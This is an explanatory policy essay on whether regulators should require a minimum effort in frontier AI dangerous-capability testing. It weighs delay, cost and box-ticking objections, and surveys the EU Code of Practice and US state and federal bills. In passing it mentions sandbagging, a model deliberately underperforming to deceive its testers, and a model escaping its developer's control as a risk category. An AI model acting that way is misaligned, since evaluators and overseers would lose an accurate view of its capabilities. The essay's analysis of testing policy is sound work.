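# Release delays and compliance burden as objections to required minimum effort in AI capability testing

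## What is a minimum for elicitation effort, and what are the objections to it?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities before they release it. For example, they test whether the model could break into a computer network with little human guidance or help a novice make a biological weapon. The results depend partly on the model and partly on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing time or further training. Under-elicitation is testing that finds less capability than the model's users or misusers could obtain from it.

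An effort minimum sets the least time, compute, staff or technique that a developer must put into elicitation before release. Without one, each developer decides for itself how much elicitation is enough. The Safety and Security chapter of the July 2025 EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) contains requirements of this type. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and this chapter as relevant only to a limited number of providers. Several American laws and bills deal with the same testing. Critics say that effort minimums slow releases, favour large developers and turn testing into box-ticking. Defenders answer that too little testing also causes harm, most of which falls on people other than the developers.

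### What a failed test leaves open

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested with too little effort or skill. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. They see no principled way to tell whether testers have reached the limit of a model's abilities, since further training, new tools or a new way of prompting could let it complete a task it had failed.

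METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, proposed a way to sort a model's failures in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation. It calls a failure "spurious" when the fix is easy and has little to do with what the model can do, for example when a bug cut off the task instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds or submitted an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. Some cases sit in between, such as a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. METR recommends that testers fix every spurious failure, try in good faith to train away the real ones on practice tasks, and count only the remaining failures against the model. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this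 way.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may fail a task that it could have solved with a larger budget of tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. Their study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Repeated attempts show the effect in its simplest form. Suppose that a model solves a task in 2% of independent attempts, and that whoever runs it can recognise a success. If p is the success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.02 this gives

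- 10 attempts: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%
- 100 attempts: 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts, a tester who stops after ten has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, and may well report that the model cannot do the task. A misuser who makes a hundred attempts with the same model will probably succeed at least once. The tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

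Ten straight failures let a tester more or less rule out a success rate above about 26%, because a model with a higher rate would fail ten times in a row less than one time in twenty. A hundred straight failures lower that limit to about 3%. But these limits apply only to the set-up that was tested. A better tool or a longer token budget changes the success rate, and no number of attempts with the old set-up can bound the rate with the new one.

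The example assumes independence and recognition. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that success becomes near certain in the long run even if attempts are not independent, as long as the next attempt always has at least some fixed chance of working, however many have failed. This condition does not hold when the model cannot do the task at all. A model that averages 2% over fifty tasks might always solve one of them and never solve the other forty-nine, in which case a hundred attempts would achieve no more than one.

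The misuser's ability to recognise a correct answer matters more. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems for which a model produced at least one correct answer kept rising with more samples, past 95%, while the success of common automatic methods for picking out the correct answer levelled off at around 100 samples. Under the formulas in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), if the misuser's check catches only half of the correct answers and never passes a wrong one, the effective success rate per attempt falls from 2% to 1%, and a hundred attempts succeed 63% of the time instead of 87%. Accepting wrong answers does more damage. If the check catches every correct answer but also passes 5% of the wrong ones, a misuser who picks an accepted answer at random will be right at most 29% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. The example therefore fits hacking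 better than biology, because a hacker can see whether an exploit opens the target machine, whereas a novice may have no quick way to tell a working laboratory protocol from a broken one.

### The kinds of effort that a rule can fix

Elicitation has several ingredients, and a rule can set a minimum for any of them.

- Days: a rule can require a testing period of a certain length, for which the Code offers 20 business days as an example.
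- Compute and tokens: a rule can set how long the model may work on each attempt and how many attempts it gets.
- Staff: a rule can require a certain number of testers, or testers with particular expertise, such as virologists for biological risks.
- Tools: a rule can require testers to connect the model to the software that its users will have, such as a web browser or a command line.
- Further training: a rule can require testers to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on examples of the task in question.
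- Access to a version without safeguards: a rule can require tests on a copy of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, a practice that *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss model, describes for its own release candidates.

More of one kind of elicitation effort does not reliably make up for a lack of another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) expects external evaluators, who test the model independently of its developer, to find only obvious vulnerabilities when they have basic access, little information about the model and no time to design their own tests. More time would solve only part of that problem. The benefits of extra effort also vary by test. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit several answers helped on all five benchmarks where they examined it, while a larger token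 budget helped a great deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. A rule that set only a token budget would therefore reveal much more about a model's capabilities in some fields than in others.

A minimum can be a standard rather than a number. The most natural standard is that testers should get as much out of the model as the people who might misuse it. The Code also contains a standard of this kind. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* that testers should calibrate their effort to what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Barnett and Thiergart go further and want testers to outperform attackers, which they think is likely against amateurs but doubtful against states. An inspector can check a number in minutes, but it may be out of date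 within a year. A standard stays current as techniques change, but it leads to arguments about whether a given developer has met it.

Neither form guarantees that testers will find everything a system can do, so a test result remains a lower bound on its capabilities. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out tiers of testing that run from a few days of automated tests to several weeks of expert work, and says the institute still has "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated actor could get out of a system.

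### Disclosure, audits and licences

People often confuse effort minimums with three other rules about the same tests. One example shows how they differ. A developer gives its new model ten attempts at a hacking task one afternoon, sees it fail all ten, and wants to release it the next morning.

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish how it tests and what it found, but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Under such a rule, the release can go ahead as long as the developer reports the ten attempts, and outsiders can then discount the result for themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists what such a report might contain in 28 criteria, divided into six groups, one of which covers elicitation. The argument for publishing this much detail is that a capability claim without the elicitation behind it is, in the words of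 *Frontier Lag* (2026), "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) likewise recommends that developers publish capability as a lower bound, together with the test conditions. For models whose weights anyone can download, it goes beyond disclosure and calls for elicitation testing before release, because the developer loses control afterwards.

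An audit compares what the developer did with what it had promised to do. A developer that spent an afternoon on ten attempts would pass if its own safety framework had promised ten attempts, but fail if it had promised fine-tuning. An auditor could work along the lines of METR's guidelines, in which a third party reads the transcripts of the test runs and confirms that each failure has an explanation and falls into an acceptable category. The audit is less useful when the promise is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks for showing that its elicitation would match that of potential threat actors, because the framework named techniques such as fine-tuning and tool use but never tied them to what those actors would do. An auditor could hold that developer only to the techniques it had listed.

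A licence gives the release decision to a regulator, which could refuse after a year of excellent testing or approve after a single afternoon of testing if it thought the model harmless on other grounds. A licence based on negative test results would run directly into the lower-bound problem. UK AISI considers the science too new for evaluations to certify a system as safe, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

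The afternoon of ten attempts does not meet an effort minimum, whatever the results. Once the developer has done the required work, the minimum alone does not stop the release, even if the tests revealed something alarming. Another rule has to govern what happens next. Legislators can combine all four, which is one reason people confuse them.

### The objections and the reply, premise by premise

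The objection from delay concerns added delay, which is how many days later a release happens because of a rule.

- D1. An effort minimum makes developers do testing that they would not otherwise have done.
- D2. At least part of this testing holds up the release, because it cannot run alongside other work.
- D3. Each day of added delay has a cost: users wait for a better product, the developer loses revenue, and rivals outside the rule's reach gain ground.
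- D4. The extra testing seldom changes what the developer does with the model, so it prevents too little harm to make up for that cost.
- Conclusion: an effort minimum costs more than it is worth.

D1 and D2 are separate claims, since a developer could do weeks of additional testing and still release on the planned day.

The objection from advantage to large developers has to do with who can afford the rule.

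- L1. Most of the cost of meeting an effort minimum is fixed: testing a model costs about the same whatever its developer earns.
- L2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's.
- L3. The rule applies to developers small enough for that share to matter.
- L4. Some of them will release later, give up on frontier models or never start, and competition will suffer.
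- Conclusion: an effort minimum protects the largest developers from their rivals.

L1 is about the shape of the costs, and L3 is about the scope of the law. A legislator can make L3 false without affecting L1 by exempting companies below a certain revenue.

According to the objection from box-ticking, the rule would buy the wrong thing even if it were cheap.

- B1. An inspector can verify hours, tokens and headcount, and can hardly verify skill or ingenuity.
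- B2. Good elicitation depends largely on skill and ingenuity.
- B3. A developer under the rule will meet the verifiable part as cheaply as it can.
- B4. Work done to satisfy the inspector crowds out better testing, or gives outsiders a false sense of safety.
- Conclusion: an effort minimum produces records of testing without better knowledge of the model.

B1 to B3 would make the rule useless. It takes B4 to make it harmful.

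The reply from defenders is an argument about an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it.

- R1. The less effort a developer puts into elicitation, the likelier it is to miss a dangerous capability that others will later find.
- R2. Had the developer known of the capability, it would have added safeguards or held the model back, and so prevented some of the harm.
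- R3. Most of the harm falls on third parties, and neither courts nor insurers nor customers charge it to the developer.
- R4. The developer pays for all of the testing and bears only a fraction of the harm, so it stops testing too early.
- R5. An effort minimum moves testing closer to the right amount, and costs less than the harm it prevents.
- Conclusion: the law should set some minimum.

Suppose another week of testing would cost a developer $1 million and prevent an expected $5 million of harm, a tenth of which the developer would have borne. The week would save the developer only $0.5 million, so even a careful, honest developer that considers only its own finances would skip it, although society as a whole would be $4 million better off with the testing.

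The reply conflicts with the objection from delay at D4 and R2. If further testing seldom changes what a developer does, knowing more would have prevented little harm. The other two objections challenge R5 but not R1 to R4. Someone can believe that developers test too little and that other people are harmed as a result, and still prefer a disclosure rule or stricter liability to a minimum that small companies cannot afford or that large ones meet only on paper.

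## What do the EU Code and the American laws and bills require?

The EU Code comes closer than any other rules now in use to requiring a minimum testing effort. California and New York make developers publish how they test but let them decide how much testing to do. Most of the 2026 federal proposals would add outside reviewers or emergency powers, and one would let an official set minimum requirements later.

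### Appendix 3 of the Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them. The Code describes one way to meet this requirement. Its testing rules are in Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They apply to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before it puts a model on the EU market. Quicker checks during development, such as automated tests at chosen points in training, do not have to meet these rules.

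Section 3.2 requires developers to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A developer could therefore hardly defend weak elicitation by saying that its competitors do the same. The techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). The methods the Code lists include more computing time, fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and better tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps).

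Section 3.2 also sets two minimums for elicitation. It must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and it must match the model's expected use. For example, a company that plans to sell its model as a coding assistant with command-line access has to test it with a command line. The company must also consider any uses of similar models that it knows about and cannot rule out for its own.

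The comparison with misusers can be strict or lenient depending on who they are, which the developer decides when it writes the risk scenario. Ten attempts at a hacking task in testing would match an amateur who gives up after ten, but would be far too few to match a criminal group that can make a hundred. The requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques limits this freedom because it applies whichever misuser the developer has in mind.

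Section 3.4 is about people and resources. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests three signs of this: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. The teams must also get

- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards
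- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- enough staff, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is
- time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results.

The engineering support is meant to address much the same failures that METR calls spurious. The only numbers in this section are the three years of experience and a minimum time: "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Compute, staff and engineering budgets only have to be adequate.

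The 20 days are an example of adequate time, not a waiting period. A developer that took ten days would not automatically break the Code, but it would need a good reason why ten were enough for that risk and method. The 20 days also cover all the work on an evaluation, so a team that builds new tests might have only a few days left for elicitation, while a team that reuses old ones could spend most of the 20 days on it. Section 3.4 does not require developers to wait until the final model is ready before starting the 20 days, or to test for one risk after another.

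Section 3.5 also requires a developer to have qualified external evaluators test the model. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time under the same rules as its own teams, and may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their express permission. The requirement does not apply if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

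The second exception may matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. The Code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security. But the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, has still been working with outside experts on detailed requirements for qualification and independence.

Together, these provisions amount to a minimum effort requirement, written as a standard with one number as a guide. Ten attempts in an afternoon would almost certainly fall short. Developers could still dispute how much effort the Code requires, because its recitals say that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that a developer may deserve recognition for cheaper methods if it can demonstrate equal or better safety.

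### Who signed the Code, and how the Commission enforces the Act

No developer has to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the testing rules. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list in September 2026.

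A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the AI Act, and must show in some other way that its evaluations are good enough. According to the Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk, so releasing such a model's weights does not exempt its developer.

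The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have a transition period (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026), so not every model on the market is subject to them yet.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists external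 evaluations among the subjects. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for the Commission's evaluations of AI models. The official text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allows the Commission to demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including to its weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what its testers do. It could therefore repeat a developer's tests with more effort to find out whether the original result was too low, which a regulator could not do under a disclosure rule alone.

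The same regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. It must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and have evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. Poor elicitation could presumably count as the breach, but the urgent risk is hard to show for a model that nobody has tested properly.

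On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The same article gives the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

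Arab48 reports that in October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, and that Virkkunen spoke of guidance on how companies should evaluate their models and how long that takes. Such guidance could turn the 20-day example into a firmer expectation, but Arab48 gives no details of it. Any fine would also take time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

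A standard like "at least state of the art" also needs officials who can recognise the state of the art. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit top technical staff on better terms. They also wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, for example every two years, which is a long time given how quickly elicitation techniques change.

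### State laws

California's SB 1047 of 2024 was the first prominent American attempt to make this kind of testing compulsory. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, consider how people might modify the model after training, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

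But SB 1047 did not specify an amount of testing, such as a number of days, attempts or testers. Its general standard was reasonable care. A court might have decided after a disaster that ten attempts in an afternoon did not meet that standard, but the developer would have had little guidance beforehand on how much testing was enough.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), he now proposes federal safety requirements with independently verified standards.

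California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which third parties took part. The law does not specify how much elicitation developers must commit to in the framework.

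SB 53 still offers some protection against under-elicitation. If a developer commits in its framework to fine-tuning and expert testers, it breaks the law by skipping them to meet a launch date. But the developer writes its own commitments and can revise them, as long as it publishes and justifies material changes. A company that expects strict enforcement also has a reason to commit to less.

New York's RAISE Act exists in two versions, and the one the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It required a detailed testing procedure to assess whether someone could misuse or modify the model, combine it with other software or run it with more computing power. These are some of the main ways misusers get more out of a model than its testers did, so the text dealt with elicitation more directly than SB 53 does. It also prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of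 critical harm. Like SB 1047, it did not specify how much testing was enough.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments, which were passed in 2026. The amended act largely follows SB 53. It requires developers to publish a framework, which replaces the original testing duty, and does not prohibit risky releases. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul's stated reason was that the law would build on California's framework and create a unified benchmark among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. This is a reason to avoid differences between states, but it does not show that the original testing duty was too burdensome, although developers had complained about that too.

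Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. The audits make it riskier for a developer to quietly cut short the tests it promised, but they do not determine how much testing it must promise.

The enacted laws in California and New York thus set no minimum effort for capability testing. Illinois adds a check on developers' conduct but does not specify an amount of elicitation. Of these state texts, the original RAISE Act came closest to setting a minimum, with its list of things that testers had to consider.

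### Federal proposals in 2026

The Trump administration chose voluntary reviews in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, though it includes measures against national security risks. Developers can decline a voluntary review, so the order sets no minimum for testing effort.

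The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework much like the one in SB 53, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. They would also have to report their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new model. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether the framework itself was adequate. The verifier could object to a promise of ten attempts, which an auditor who only checked compliance could not do.

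The bill sets no number of days, attempts or testers for a developer's own tests. But it would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which would have to cover how developers assess their models for dangerous capabilities. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments. Either set of requirements could include a minimum level of effort, expressed as a number or as a standard like the one in the Code, but the requirements could also be too general to change anything.

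The verifier would report at least every six months, so a developer could release a model between reports. It would have to send a further report within seven days of finding that a new capability or a change to a model had invalidated its earlier conclusions, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. After each regular report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough.

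The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. But poor elicitation can conceal the capability that would justify an order. Emergency powers are most useful after somebody has tested the model, so they are not a substitute for a required minimum of testing effort.

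The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. States would probably be freer to add an effort minimum under her version than under a broader federal override.

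Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill that would open new models to testing 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on 29 September. The Code's example of 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is shorter, but it describes the time a team needs to do the work. Warner's bill would guarantee a period in which testing could happen, and two testers with a small compute budget could do little with 45 days of access.

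Senators from both parties were also discussing a duty of care, under which the Secretary of Commerce could have asked developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Those steps might well have included reasonable elicitation, but developers would have learned how much elicitation was required only from later decisions by officials or courts. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

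OpenAI is one of two developers that have made their own proposals. Its blueprint provides for an outside evaluator that cannot block a release and must finish by a deadline. The deadline protects the developer from an open-ended review, but it also limits testing time and does not guarantee that the evaluator tests for long enough. If time runs out, the release can go ahead with whatever the evaluator has found by then.

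Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 and later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft, which is private and at an early stage. The draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans and reports. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk the bill covers. Baker Botts mentions no minimum number of days, amount of compute or number of staff.

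Under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable, near-term and about as large as in the FRONTIER Act, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model, and the law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An inadequately tested model would therefore stay on the market unless someone found evidence of a specific danger.

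Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, regardless of how much testing a developer did.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, which somewhat improved the prospects for legislation. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation, and that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring expect new bills but consider their scope and timing uncertain, because a Republican president has to sign them or Congress has to override his veto.

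### The texts side by side

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Duty to test | Stated minimum of effort | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Yes, for signatories; the AI Act also requires evaluations from non-signatories | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches relevant misusers; 20 business days as an example | None in the Code; the Commission can restrict or recall models under the AI Act |
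| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes | None | Prohibition on releases with unreasonable risk, enforceable in court |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | As the developer's own framework promises | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Superseded by the 2026 amendments | Yes | None, but a list of things that testing must consider | Prohibition on releases with unreasonable risk |
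| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | As the developer's own framework promises | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Outside audits | None in the audit duty | None in the audit duty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Issued June 2026 | Voluntary reviews | None | None; rules out mandatory licensing |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, under revision | As the framework promises, with an outside verifier for the largest developers | None in the bill, but regulations could set one | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
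| Warner's bill | Blocked 29 September 2026 | Access for testing 45 days before release | A period of access, but no amount of work | None in the access rule |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Review by an outside evaluator | None; the evaluator has a deadline | None for the evaluator |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, shared with Congress | Yes, with regular outside reviews | None in Baker Botts' summary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

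### Which American objections apply to an effort minimum

The American laws and bills do not specify an amount of elicitation, so most objections to them concerned other duties, mainly testing in general, audits and liability. These objections apply only partly to a required minimum effort.

The objection about liability applies least to an effort minimum. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that developers would be liable for harm that other people caused with modified versions of their models, which is especially hard to prevent once the weights are public. A developer complies with an effort minimum by doing the required work, even if someone later misuses the model. Legislators could also make developers liable for the resulting harm, but that would be a separate rule.

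Complaints about the cost of audits and paperwork also apply to some extent to an effort minimum, which costs money too, but the amounts may be very different. An auditor mainly needs access to records and staff, while elicitation needs computing power and specialists who could be doing other work. An estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer is therefore of little use for estimating the cost of four weeks of expert testing.

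Newsom's objection to size-based thresholds applies to any minimum that covers only the largest models. It also applies to the Code, because the AI Act presumes systemic risk above a certain amount of training compute. But the objection is about which models a minimum should cover, so someone who accepts it could still want a minimum for every model with dangerous capabilities, whatever its size.

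Hochul's argument for consistency would be a strong objection to a minimum testing effort required by only one state. If New York required four weeks of testing and California did not, a developer would have to either follow the stricter rule everywhere or release its model later in New York. The argument is much weaker against a federal minimum, which would apply in every state. It could even support a federal minimum close to the Code's standard, since the large American developers that signed the Code have already agreed to meet that standard in Europe.

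## How long would a minimum hold back a release, and what would that cost?

A rule that requires 20 business days of testing may delay a release by less than that, because much of the testing can run alongside work the developer would do anyway, such as fixing bugs and preparing the launch. The amount of overlap depends on when testers get a version of the model worth testing.

### When required testing adds days

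Count the days from any starting point. If a testable version exists on day T, the rule requires R calendar days of testing, and the developer plans to release the model on day P, then

added delay = max(0, T + R − P)

When testing would end before day P, the added delay is zero, because finishing early does not bring the release forward.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on day 100 and has a near-final version on day 65 and the final version on day 93. The table compares the Code's example of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, with the 45 days in Senator Warner's bill.

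| Required period | Testing starts on the near-final version (day 65) | Testing starts on the final version (day 93) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 65 + 28 − 100 = −7, so no delay | 93 + 28 − 100 = 21 days |
| 45 days | 65 + 45 − 100 = 10 days | 93 + 45 − 100 = 38 days |

With these dates, the delay changes by three or four weeks depending on the version chosen, and by 10 to 17 days depending on which of the two periods is used.

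The table assumes that all testers start together and examine all the risks at the same time. If outside evaluators started only after the developer's own team had finished, two periods of 28 days would take 56 days, and even testing that began on day 65 would delay the release by 21 days. The Code does not require this order, but a developer short of computers or specialists might have to follow it.

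The formula also covers only the time until the tests end. If the tests reveal something alarming, the developer may hold the model back longer while it adds safeguards. Critics can hardly call this extra delay a waste, since testing is meant to find such problems.

Starting early risks testing a model that differs from the one released. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that a model can change so much in the 20 business days before release that the evaluators' results no longer apply to it.

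If a developer deliberately changes a model already on the market enough to undermine the model's safety case, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires it to complete a new full risk assessment before releasing the change. The developer does not have to repeat the parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. The same allowance applies before a first release, so a developer can test early as long as it can defend the claim that its early results still hold.

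A sensible compromise is a long test of the near-final version followed by a short check of the final one. If the check takes r days, the release has to wait for whichever ends later:

added delay = max(0, T(near-final) + R − P, T(final) + r − P)

A 28-day test starting on day 65, followed by a 10-day check starting on day 93, would add 3 days of delay instead of 21. The check could repeat the tasks that the near-final version came closest to solving. Ten days would probably be too short to find an ability that appeared only in the last weeks of training. Testers can reduce the risk of missing such an ability by fine-tuning the near-final version on the dangerous tasks to get some idea of what further training could bring out.

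Writing up the results need not delay the release for long. Under the Code, a developer can send its full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late, if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, so the developer has to run the tests behind that judgement before sending it.

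### How long testing takes now

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with a forthcoming model, whereas testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months. The newspaper also reported that developers often tested checkpoints (versions saved during training) instead of the final model. The article relied largely on people who had worked on the tests, and it is now a year and a half old. But METR also said it did its evaluation of OpenAI's o3, published the same month as the article, in a relatively short time.

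Outside evaluators did not get much more time afterwards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that they had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. As of January 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. The paper's survey covers public information, so it may have missed longer periods under confidential agreements.

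The right-hand column of the table covers the case where evaluators have a week with the final version. Raising that to 28 days would delay the release by 21 days, unless the evaluators started on an earlier version. UK AISI's more thorough tests take several weeks, so a shorter period would rule some of them out.

Published access periods are much less informative about the developer's own tests. An internal team can test checkpoints for months before outsiders get access, and a developer that already does this may meet a 28-day minimum without delaying its launch. Delay is therefore a stronger objection to a minimum for outside evaluators than to one for internal teams.

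Better access to a model can save evaluators some time. If they can see the probability that it assigns to each possible next token, they need fewer samples to reach a statistically reliable result. But this does not help an evaluator who needs three weeks to build a new test.

The Trump administration's 2026 negotiations with developers give some idea of how much time companies would accept. A draft executive order in May reportedly asked for access 90 days before release, and some companies wanted 14, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Trump cancelled the signing because he worried that the order would be too burdensome, then signed it after one change, according to the blogger thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government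 access to frontier models* that the final order asks for up to 30 days.

On the schedule above, a mandatory 90-day period would have delayed the release by 55 days if testing of the near-final version counted, and by 83 days if only testing of the final version did. A 14-day period would have caused no delay in the first case and 7 days in the second. Fears about delay clearly shaped even a voluntary scheme, but they are much better founded for a 90-day minimum than for a 28-day one.

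### What a month is worth at the frontier

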